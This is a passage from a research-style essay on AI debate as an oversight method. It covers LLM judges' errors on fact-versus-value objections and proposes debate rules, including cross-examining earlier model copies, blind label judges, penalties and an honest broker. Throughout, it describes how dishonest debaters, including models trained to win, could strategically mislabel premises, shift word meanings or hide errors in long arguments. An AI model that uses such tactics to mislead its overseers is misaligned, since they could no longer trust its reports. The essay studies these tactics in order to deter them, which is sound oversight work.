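The adjudicator didn't accept every objection. In one exchange, the Empiricist defined free will as responding to reasons without compulsion, then cited evidence that people do respond to reasons. The Supernaturalist called this circular. The adjudicator disagreed, comparing it to defining water as H₂O and then testing a sample. The comparison answers the charge of circularity but doesn't show that the Empiricist's definition captures what people care about when they ask whether they are free. A debater could pass the same check by defining a "safe" street to suit its case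 and then citing evidence that a street meets that definition.

In another exchange, the Supernaturalist argued that people have free will because they experience themselves as choosing. The Empiricist objected that this assumes such experiences are reliable, and the Supernaturalist offered further support for the assumption. The adjudicator found this support weak and also cited a rule that merely strengthening an argument in reply to an objection counts as conceding the objection. Such a rule would be harmful in disputes about labels, because debaters who answered an objection by stating their bridge premise would lose the exchange for doing what the opponent had asked.

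The rule also makes it harder to interpret the share of objections that an adjudicator upholds. If an adjudicator upheld nearly every objection that a debater had derived a norm from facts alone, this might show skill, since policy arguments very often leave out the bridge premise. But a model's training data probably includes many texts in which someone raises the famous gap between "is" and "ought" and wins the point. The adjudicator might therefore accept the objection whenever it recognizes the wording, without checking the argument.

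To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could write each argument in two versions, one that omits the bridge premise and one that states it, and raise the same objection against both. Suppose the adjudicator upholds the objection against 95 of 100 arguments that omit the premise. If it also upholds the objection against 90 of the 100 that state it, then 90 of its 185 decisions to uphold are wrong, and its verdict hardly depends on whether the premise is missing. If it upholds the objection against only 10 of the arguments that state the premise, about 90% of its decisions to uphold are correct. The test should also include arguments whose missing premise is factual, and use a different model as adjudicator, because two copies of one model may overlook the same gaps.

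Giovannelli and Kent's published exchanges also show an adjudicator letting values decide a factual dispute. The Empiricist claimed that brain activity determines people's decisions, and the Supernaturalist objected that a signal can predict a decision without causing it. The Empiricist replied that stimulating the brain changes what people decide. The adjudicator, which was weighing logic and ethics equally, wrote that this reply resolved the objection, but upheld the objection anyway on the grounds that denying free will undermines human autonomy. But whether brain activity determines decisions doesn't depend on how people would like to think of themselves. The adjudicator was following its instructions, but a judge who combines evidence and values in a single score could reject a well-supported finding about road deaths because she dislikes its implications.

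### A bad objection that a model praised

The control needs objections that experts have already judged. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of arguments on topics such as ethics, politics and AI safety. One or more raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 for overall quality, and separately for attributes such as correctness and clarity.

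One published example is an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is". The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The argument is valid, and both premises are supposed to be purely factual.

One critique is that the premise about what Aunt Dahlia believes already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05. What someone believes is a matter of fact, even if the belief is about morality. Another critique is that the value claim is in the premise that all her beliefs are true, because that premise implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The raters gave this critique between 0.95 and 1.00.

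Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9 and praised it for noticing the hidden "ought". Cooper and colleagues call this one of the model's largest mistakes in the dataset, but a fairly typical one, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without thinking much. Adding examples to the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these mistakes. The model may have reacted to the word "ought" inside a report of someone's belief, which would resemble the keyword bias that Park and colleagues found, but a single case can't establish that.

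The same mistake could easily occur in a policy debate. "Most residents think the city ought to choose 30" is a factual claim, but an opponent could call it a value claim because it contains "ought", and a judge that reasons as Opus 4 did would agree. The argument is missing the premise that the city should do what most residents think it should.

Models did better across the whole dataset than this example suggests. Cooper and colleagues compared how models ranked pairs of critiques of the same argument with how the study's main human rater ranked them. A model's loss was zero if it ranked a pair in the same order as the rater, and otherwise was the difference between the rater's two scores. Random ranking gave an average loss of 0.173, compared with 0.099 for Claude Opus 4 and 0.080 for GPT-5, the best model. Stronger models generally did better, so models released since then probably do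 better still. Extra reasoning before answering made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's loss from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112.

These averages cover many kinds of argument, so they don't show how often models misjudge objections about facts and values. Some of the success may also come from style. The researchers' own long critiques were almost always strong, while the model-written ones were disproportionately weak, so a model could do fairly well by recognizing who wrote a critique.

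### Detecting a strategic label

Researchers have tested whether models can detect values more directly than they have tested the other abilities a judge would need, but mainly on single sentences and with definitions that don't quite fit debates. They have tested only indirectly whether models can find unstated premises, by asking them to recognize an argument's purpose or rate someone else's objection. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model can show that a debater chose a label because it helped the debater's side.

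Showing this would take a side-swap test, in which an annotator only records whether the debater presented the premise as a finding. The annotator would still be useful despite quite a few mistakes. In the earlier example, the debater called the bridge premise factual in 72% of debates on one side and 28% on the other, a gap of 44 percentage points. If the annotator recorded the wrong label at random 20% of the time, the figures would become about 63% and 37%, and the gap would shrink to 26 points. That is still more than chance would usually produce with 50 debates on each side.

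Mistakes that depend on which side a claim supports would be much worse. Pietroń and colleagues found that models tended to mistake neutral sentences about the death penalty for arguments against it, and neutral sentences about marijuana for arguments for legalizing it. Suppose an annotator similarly tended to label claims in favour of slower traffic as scientific findings and claims in favour of faster traffic as opinions. Its labels would show a gap between the two sides even if the debater had labeled the premise identically on both, and the annotator's bias would look like relabeling by the debater.

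## How could the rules of a debate make mislabeling unprofitable?

A judge who recognizes false labels removes only part of the incentive to use them. In the earlier calculation, a debater benefits from a false label when the chance of getting caught is low enough, given the gain if nobody notices and the penalty if somebody does. The rules of a debate can raise that chance, reduce the gain or increase the penalty. Researchers have used some rules of this kind for other purposes, but nobody appears to have measured how any of them affects mislabeling.

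| Rule | Has anyone tried it? | How it would discourage mislabeling |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters label every premise | No, only proposed | Raises the chance of getting caught |
| Debaters state their bridge premise | No, only proposed | Lowers the gain |
| Debaters cross-examine earlier copies of each other | Yes, informally, in debates about physics | Raises the chance of getting caught |
| A second judge, who doesn't know the sides, rules on labels | Only a similar role, for questions about wording | Raises the chance of getting caught |
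| Debaters pay for false labels | No, only proposed | Raises the penalty |
| Debaters pay for failed challenges | Only a similar payment, for steering the debate | Keeps true objections credible, which raises the chance of getting caught |
| Judges record whether they agree before they label | Yes, but only to measure their beliefs | May raise the chance of getting caught when a false label suits the judge |
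| A third agent lists the options and value weights | No, only proposed | Lowers the gain |

### Labeling every premise

The simplest rule requires each debater to list its premises and label each one. A debater who says the evidence shows that 30 is the right limit must then write "factual" beside the sentence, which gives the opponent a specific error to point to.

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a similar discipline for AI systems in general. A system would complete a structured record of its reasoning before it saved a memory or carried out a plan. The record gives each claim a type before anyone tests it, because different types of claim need different tests.

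Their policy example is the argument that ads can deceive people, so they should not appear in children's programs. Chang and Chang split it into five premises:

1. Some ads can deceive. (empirical)
2. Children are vulnerable to deception. (empirical)
3. Exposure to ads in children's programs can harm children. (causal)
4. Removing the ads would reduce that harm. (causal)
5. Protecting children from deception outweighs the costs of removing the ads. (normative)

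The first four are factual claims in the sense used here, but they need different kinds of evidence. For the second, Chang and Chang point out that the advertising industry recognizes in its own rules that younger children may not understand that an ad is meant to persuade them. The fourth is a prediction about what would happen if someone intervened, so showing that children who see more ads are worse off isn't enough. An evaluator would have to compare a ban with alternatives such as parental controls. No evidence can settle the fifth, so the evaluator has to state which criteria it applied and ask whose interests are missing, such as those of poorer families who rely on free programs.

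Chang and Chang then write a stronger version of the argument: young children have trouble recognizing persuasion, and if ads predictably increase deception or family pressure and milder controls are insufficient, a ban or restriction is justified. They consider its value premise explicit, but they left out the fifth premise, which weighs protection against its drawbacks. Someone could accept everything before "justified" and still think that losing free programs would be worse. They also write that ads "exploit" children and that the persuasion is "unfair", which are value judgments. Even people trying to separate facts from values can drop a bridge premise when they rewrite an argument.

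A debate therefore needs a separate rule that each side state its bridge premise. Chang and Chang suggest asking, "your argument assumes W; is that your assumption?" If the speaker agrees, the premise becomes part of the argument. If the speaker doesn't confirm a plausible premise, the evaluator can add it but must mark it as the evaluator's own. If no plausible premise would connect the reasons to the conclusion, the step fails. In a debate, both sides should answer before seeing each other's reply, so that neither can keep quiet about the other's hidden premise to protect its own.

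Typing claims also lets a judge give more than one verdict. In another of Chang and Chang's examples, someone argues that students who take music lessons do better at maths, so schools should fund music to raise maths scores. The evaluator provisionally accepts the association, reserves judgment on whether the lessons cause the higher scores, and rejects the policy conclusion as it stands. A judge of the speed-limit debate could likewise accept the figure of 4 deaths but reject the exchange rate between deaths and hours.

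TRACE is a proposal, and its examples illustrate the method but don't test its performance. A language model would usually assign the types, and Chang and Chang warn that one wrong type spoils every later check. For important decisions, they propose that the system defer or turn to an outside adjudicator when a type is uncertain.

Debaters could also label a value judgment "mixed" to make it seem better supported. To prevent this, the opponent should be able to demand that they split a mixed claim into its factual and value parts. If a debater can't or won't, the judge should not count the claim as evidence, though she may still consider it as part of the case. This would remove most of the benefit of the mislabeling.

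### Cross-examining an earlier copy

Labels don't help much if a debater can change what the labeled words mean. *Writeup* describes how Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem at OpenAI in 2019. They had people debate physics puzzles before judges who knew less physics, and wanted the judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. In free-form debates, dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them and shifted the meaning of their own words, as in the earlier examples of "the iceberg" and "not a safe speed".

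Barnes and colleagues' remedy was cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of its opponent from the moment the opponent made a claim. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't choose whichever meaning has since become convenient. The questioner may ask several times and show the judge any one of the answers.

In one example, a debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. When pressed for details, the debater says that two of them are "between 5 and 10". The opponent asks a copy of the debater what "between" means, and it answers that the range excludes 5 and includes 10. That range contains only one prime, 7, so the claim that it contains two is false. If the copy had chosen a different range, the opponent would have attacked the way the smaller claims added up. The debater therefore has to commit to one meaning before knowing which part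 of the argument the opponent will attack.

People can't be copied, so the human debaters had to imitate the procedure, for example by replaying the debate when an answer was surprising. The method suits AI systems better. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a version in which a debater erases its opponent's memory of the current context and asks whether a statement is true or false. The answer then goes back into the main debate.

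Barnes and colleagues found that cross-examination seemed to help, but they support this with examples, not measurements. In theory, cross-examination extends the problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP, if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes later told Filan that she didn't expect anyone to give strong assurance that a debate procedure that works for people would also be safe for training powerful AI systems.

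To apply the method to labels, the opponent could ask the copy, "What observation would show that your premise is false?" If the copy names one, the debater has committed to a factual claim and must defend it with evidence. If the copy says no observation could, the debater can't later call the premise a finding. Barnes and colleagues would also let the opponent show the judge an evasive answer, so that a debater can't advance an argument using a claim it refuses to commit to.

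This catches a debater who changes labels, but not one who uses the same false label throughout. The copy has also been told its side, so it may already have picked the label that helps. A stricter version would question a copy saved before it was assigned a side. That copy could interpret the premise without any information about which label would help it win. This would bring part of the side-swap test into a single debate, though nobody appears to have tried it.

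Cross-examination left another problem unsolved. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument containing an error that neither side could locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but could only say that each step had a small chance of containing the error. Honest arguments can be just as long, so judges couldn't safely reject an argument for its length.

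Requiring debaters to label each claim as fact or value might encourage them to split their arguments into many pieces and hide a mislabeled claim among them. Suppose the supporter of 30 offers forty premises, labels them all factual and hides a value judgment in one. Forty factual premises can't by themselves show what the city *should* do, so the judge knows that a label is wrong or a premise is missing, even if she can't find the error. She wouldn't have this advantage in a debate about physics. She can return the list and tell the debater to identify the value premise.

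She has no such protection when a debater passes off a fact as a value, because an argument may contain any number of value claims. Limiting the length of arguments would help. Barnes and colleagues allowed each argument two to four supporting claims and 250 characters in all.

### Letting a second judge rule on labels

Debaters also need a way to contest a label that the other side won't change. Barnes suggested to Filan that debaters could hold a side debate about whether a claim used a dubious persuasive strategy, or that separate monitors could watch for anything suspicious. A label challenge would apply the same idea to disputes over whether a premise is a fact or a value.

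Treating these challenges like ordinary arguments would be risky. The rules in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) count any unanswered argument as conceded. Under that rule, an honest debater would have to use part of its limited space to answer every false accusation or lose the point.

A second judge could decide the challenge without knowing which side it would help. This label judge would see the premise, the evidence for it and the relevant answers from cross-examination, but not the recommendation or the name of the debater. Barnes and Christiano used a similar role, a "question-definer" who explained what unclearly worded physics problems meant without seeing the debate or knowing the right answer.

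Hiding the sides may not be enough, because anyone who reads "preventing a death is worth more than 100,000 hours of delay" can guess that it supports a lower speed limit. A label judge who wants slower traffic might then accept it as factual. One partial remedy is to show some label judges the premise and others its negation. Both versions should get the same label, because the negation of a factual claim is also factual, whichever of the two is true, and the negation of a value claim is also a value claim. If label judges called "the lower limit would prevent 4 deaths" factual in 90 of 100 trials, but "the lower limit would not prevent 4 deaths" factual in only 60, the difference would suggest bias.

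A judge who makes the same mistake on both versions would pass this check. For example, a judge who treats every prediction as opinion would mislabel both sentences about the 4 deaths. So the organizers would also need to test label judges on premises whose categories are already clear.

Using several judges doesn't automatically solve the problem. The AI jury in *When Two LLMs Debate* was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions, and the researchers had no expert verdicts to show who was right. When judges do agree, they may simply share the same errors. Chang and Chang give an approximate formula for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

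*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Five judges with a correlation of 0.8 are worth only about 1.2 independent judges. If the correlation falls to 0.2, they are worth about 2.8. Five copies of one model would probably be closer to the first case.

Human panels may be the safer choice for now. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, weighted voting raised human judges' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result of any group method. No method significantly improved AI groups' accuracy, even with more judges. When similar judges discussed a case, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a wrong minority adopted the correct one. In more diverse groups, the reverse was true. The questions were factual, so the results may not apply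 to judging labels. Still, they favour having people vote separately over having copies of one model talk until they agree.

The main judge still forms her own impression of each premise. Before she labels it, she could record whether she agrees with it and how confident she is. The same experiment collected beliefs and confidence from every judge before the debates, so it doesn't show what recording alone achieves. Graham and Yair's surveys suggest that recording her view first would make labels less partisan without making more of them correct. Once a judge has labeled a few dozen premises, others could also use the record to check whether she tends to call premises factual when she agrees with them.

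### What false labels and false challenges should cost

Barnes and colleagues let a debater concede an objection, which then becomes part of the debater's argument. This saves time and is fair to someone who has made an honest mistake. But if conceding a false label carried no penalty, a debater could always gain by trying one, because the debater would return to the honest label if the opponent noticed.

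Suppose winning a debate is worth 100 points and a debater who concedes a false label gives the opponent 20 points. In the earlier value-as-fact example, the false label raised the chance of winning from 40% to 80%, a gain worth 40 points. With the penalty, the debater benefits on average only if the opponent challenges fewer than two thirds of false labels, since 40/(40 + 20) is about 0.67. In the fact-as-value example, the gain was 30 points, so the threshold is 30/(30 + 20), or 60%. If the opponent challenges 90% of false labels, both kinds of mislabeling lose points on average. A debater who refuses to concede and then loses the ruling should give the opponent at least 20 points.

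These payments also give the opponent a reason to challenge correct labels, so a failed challenge has to cost something too. Let *q* be the chance that the label judge rules correctly, *g* what the challenger gains if it wins, and *s* what it pays if it loses. A false accusation succeeds with chance 1 − *q*, and a justified challenge with chance *q*. The charge deters the first without deterring the second if

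*g*(1 − *q*)/*q* < *s* < *gq*/(1 − *q*).

With *g* = 20 points and a label judge who is right 80% of the time, any charge between 5 and 80 points works. If she is right only 60% of the time, the charge must be between about 13 and 30 points. A charge of 10 would then be too small, because false accusations would gain 2 points on average. If she is guessing, no charge works. Here *g* is the whole gain from a successful challenge, so if a new label also changed the main judge's verdict, *g* would be larger and the charge would have to rise too.

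A debater who expects to lose may not mind a penalty that only lowers its chance of winning. One of Barnes and colleagues' proposals for human debates, which they hadn't tested, had this weakness. A team could accuse an opponent of changing an answer. A teammate would then try to tell which of two answers came from the opponent's partner, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, and a correct choice would win the whole debate. A reader pointed out that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so any team with less than a 50% chance of winning should make the accusation, even if a wrong guess meant defeat.

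To avoid this, a successful label challenge should change only the label and the score, and leave the verdict to the main judge. The deductions should come out of the debater's training reward, so that a debater who is certain to lose the debate still has reward to lose. Barnes and Christiano used a similar deduction for another purpose. Their debaters gave up a small part of their score to choose which claim the debate would examine next, which stopped a dishonest debater from returning to the same question forever.

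### An honest broker with no side

Even perfect labels don't help with a value that both debaters take for granted. A third agent, modelled on Pielke's honest broker, could list the available options and the value weights under which each would be best. Its reward would not depend on which debater wins.

In the speed-limit debate, the broker might add two options to the original ones and estimate the effects of each compared with keeping the limit at 50. The new figures are also invented.

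| Option on residential streets | Deaths prevented a year | Hours of delay a year | Best option if preventing a death is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 50 | 0 | 0 | Less than 40,000 hours |
| 30 near schools only | 1 | 40,000 | 40,000 to 80,000 hours |
| 40 everywhere | 3 | 200,000 | 80,000 to 200,000 hours |
| 30 everywhere | 4 | 400,000 | More than 200,000 hours |

The last column comes from comparing each option with the next. For instance, moving from 40 to 30 everywhere prevents one more death and adds 200,000 hours of delay. In a two-sided debate between 30 and 50, a judge who thinks that preventing a death is worth 120,000 hours would choose 30. Neither debater would have any reason to tell her that a limit of 40 is better by her own standard. Its benefits exceed its delay by the equivalent of 160,000 hours, compared with 80,000 for a limit of 30.

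The table would also make a false label less useful. A judge who believed the evidence had settled the question could see from the table that the best option still depends on the value placed on preventing a death.

But the broker can hide values of its own. In this table, it counts only deaths and hours, and assumes that the policy with the best total is best. It also decides which options to include. To limit its influence, the debate's rules could let each debater add one option and one consequence to the table, and require the broker to include at least one decision rule that doesn't depend on totals. For example, under the rule "never accept a preventable death to save time", 30 everywhere would win at any exchange rate.

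A broker could also report the best option under several ethical systems, like those that users can select in Giovannelli and Kent's debates. The method that Li and colleagues used to measure values in debates could also reveal values that the debaters mention but the table omits. It wouldn't reveal a value that all three agents overlook, so people affected by the decision should also be able to add to the table.

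### The speed-limit debate under these rules

Suppose one debater argues for 30 and the other for 50 under all of these rules. Before the debate starts, the judge records that she leans towards 30, with a confidence of 60 out of 100. A debater loses 20 points to the other for a false label and 10 for a failed challenge.

The supporter of 30 lists the 4 deaths and the 400,000 hours as factual and cites a source for each. Its third premise, which it also labels factual, is "The studies show that preventing these deaths is worth the delay." The supporter of 50 questions a copy saved before the sides were assigned: "Would any result in these studies be different if preventing a death were worth only 80,000 hours?" The copy answers no, and the supporter of 50 shows the judge this answer and challenges the label. The supporter of 30 concedes, loses 20 points and restates the premise as a value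 claim: "Preventing a death is worth more than 100,000 hours of delay." It can still argue for the premise, but it can no longer present it as a result of the studies.

The supporter of 50 then says, "Whether slower traffic saves lives depends on how a community feels about cars," and labels this a value claim. The supporter of 30 asks an earlier copy what it would conclude if the city lowered the limit on a random half of its streets and deaths fell only there. The copy says this would be evidence that slower traffic saves lives. If the copy had instead said that communities might still disagree about how much those lives matter, the supporter of 30 could have used that answer to show that the premise didn't dispute the 4 deaths.

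The supporter of 50 refuses to concede, so the challenge goes to the label judge, who rules that the claim is factual. The supporter of 50 loses 20 points and has to argue about the evidence instead. It cites research suggesting that earlier studies overestimated the effect, and estimates that the lower limit would prevent only 3 deaths. This is a better argument than the first one, because if the estimate is right, preventing a death would have to be worth more than about 133,000 hours to justify the lower limit.

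Next, the supporter of 50 challenges the bridge premise that its opponent has now stated openly: "That is an empirical claim, and my opponent has cited no study." The label judge sees the premise and the earlier answer from cross-examination and rejects the challenge, so the supporter of 50 loses 10 points.

The two false labels cancel out in the score, and the false accusation leaves the supporter of 30 ahead by 10 points to minus 10. These points don't decide the debate, so the judge still has to choose between the estimates of 3 and 4 deaths and decide how much delay she would accept to prevent one death. If she chooses the estimate of 4 and would accept 120,000 hours of delay per death prevented, she rules for 30 over 50 and adds that she would have preferred the broker's option of 40.

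This example is a favorable case for the rules, because the copies answer candidly and the label judge makes no mistakes. A copy trained to win debates might have learned to call values factual whenever that helped it, whichever side it was on. The label judge would then have to decide the first challenge without a useful admission.

The procedure also takes time. Bowman describes a study in which people debated questions about short stories for several hours a week over several months, without label rules. The judges reached about 84% accuracy, but still confidently chose the wrong answer in 6 or 7% of cases. But the debates were only 68% as long as consultancies, in which a judge has a single adviser, apparently because those judges had to ask more questions to find what the adviser had left out. Opponents who look for false labels could save judges work in the same way.

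Cross-examination need not take up the judge's attention, because it happens outside the main debate and she sees only the answers that a debater quotes. Chang and Chang similarly propose running undemanding checks on everything and more demanding ones only where a problem appears. If the two debaters have 12 premises between them and each ruling takes five minutes, ruling on every label would take an hour, while ruling on only two contested ones would take ten minutes. The organizers could save more time by hearing only challenges that might change the verdict. If the same option wins under every value weight that anyone is prepared to defend, the judge can put off ruling on the bridge premise's label.
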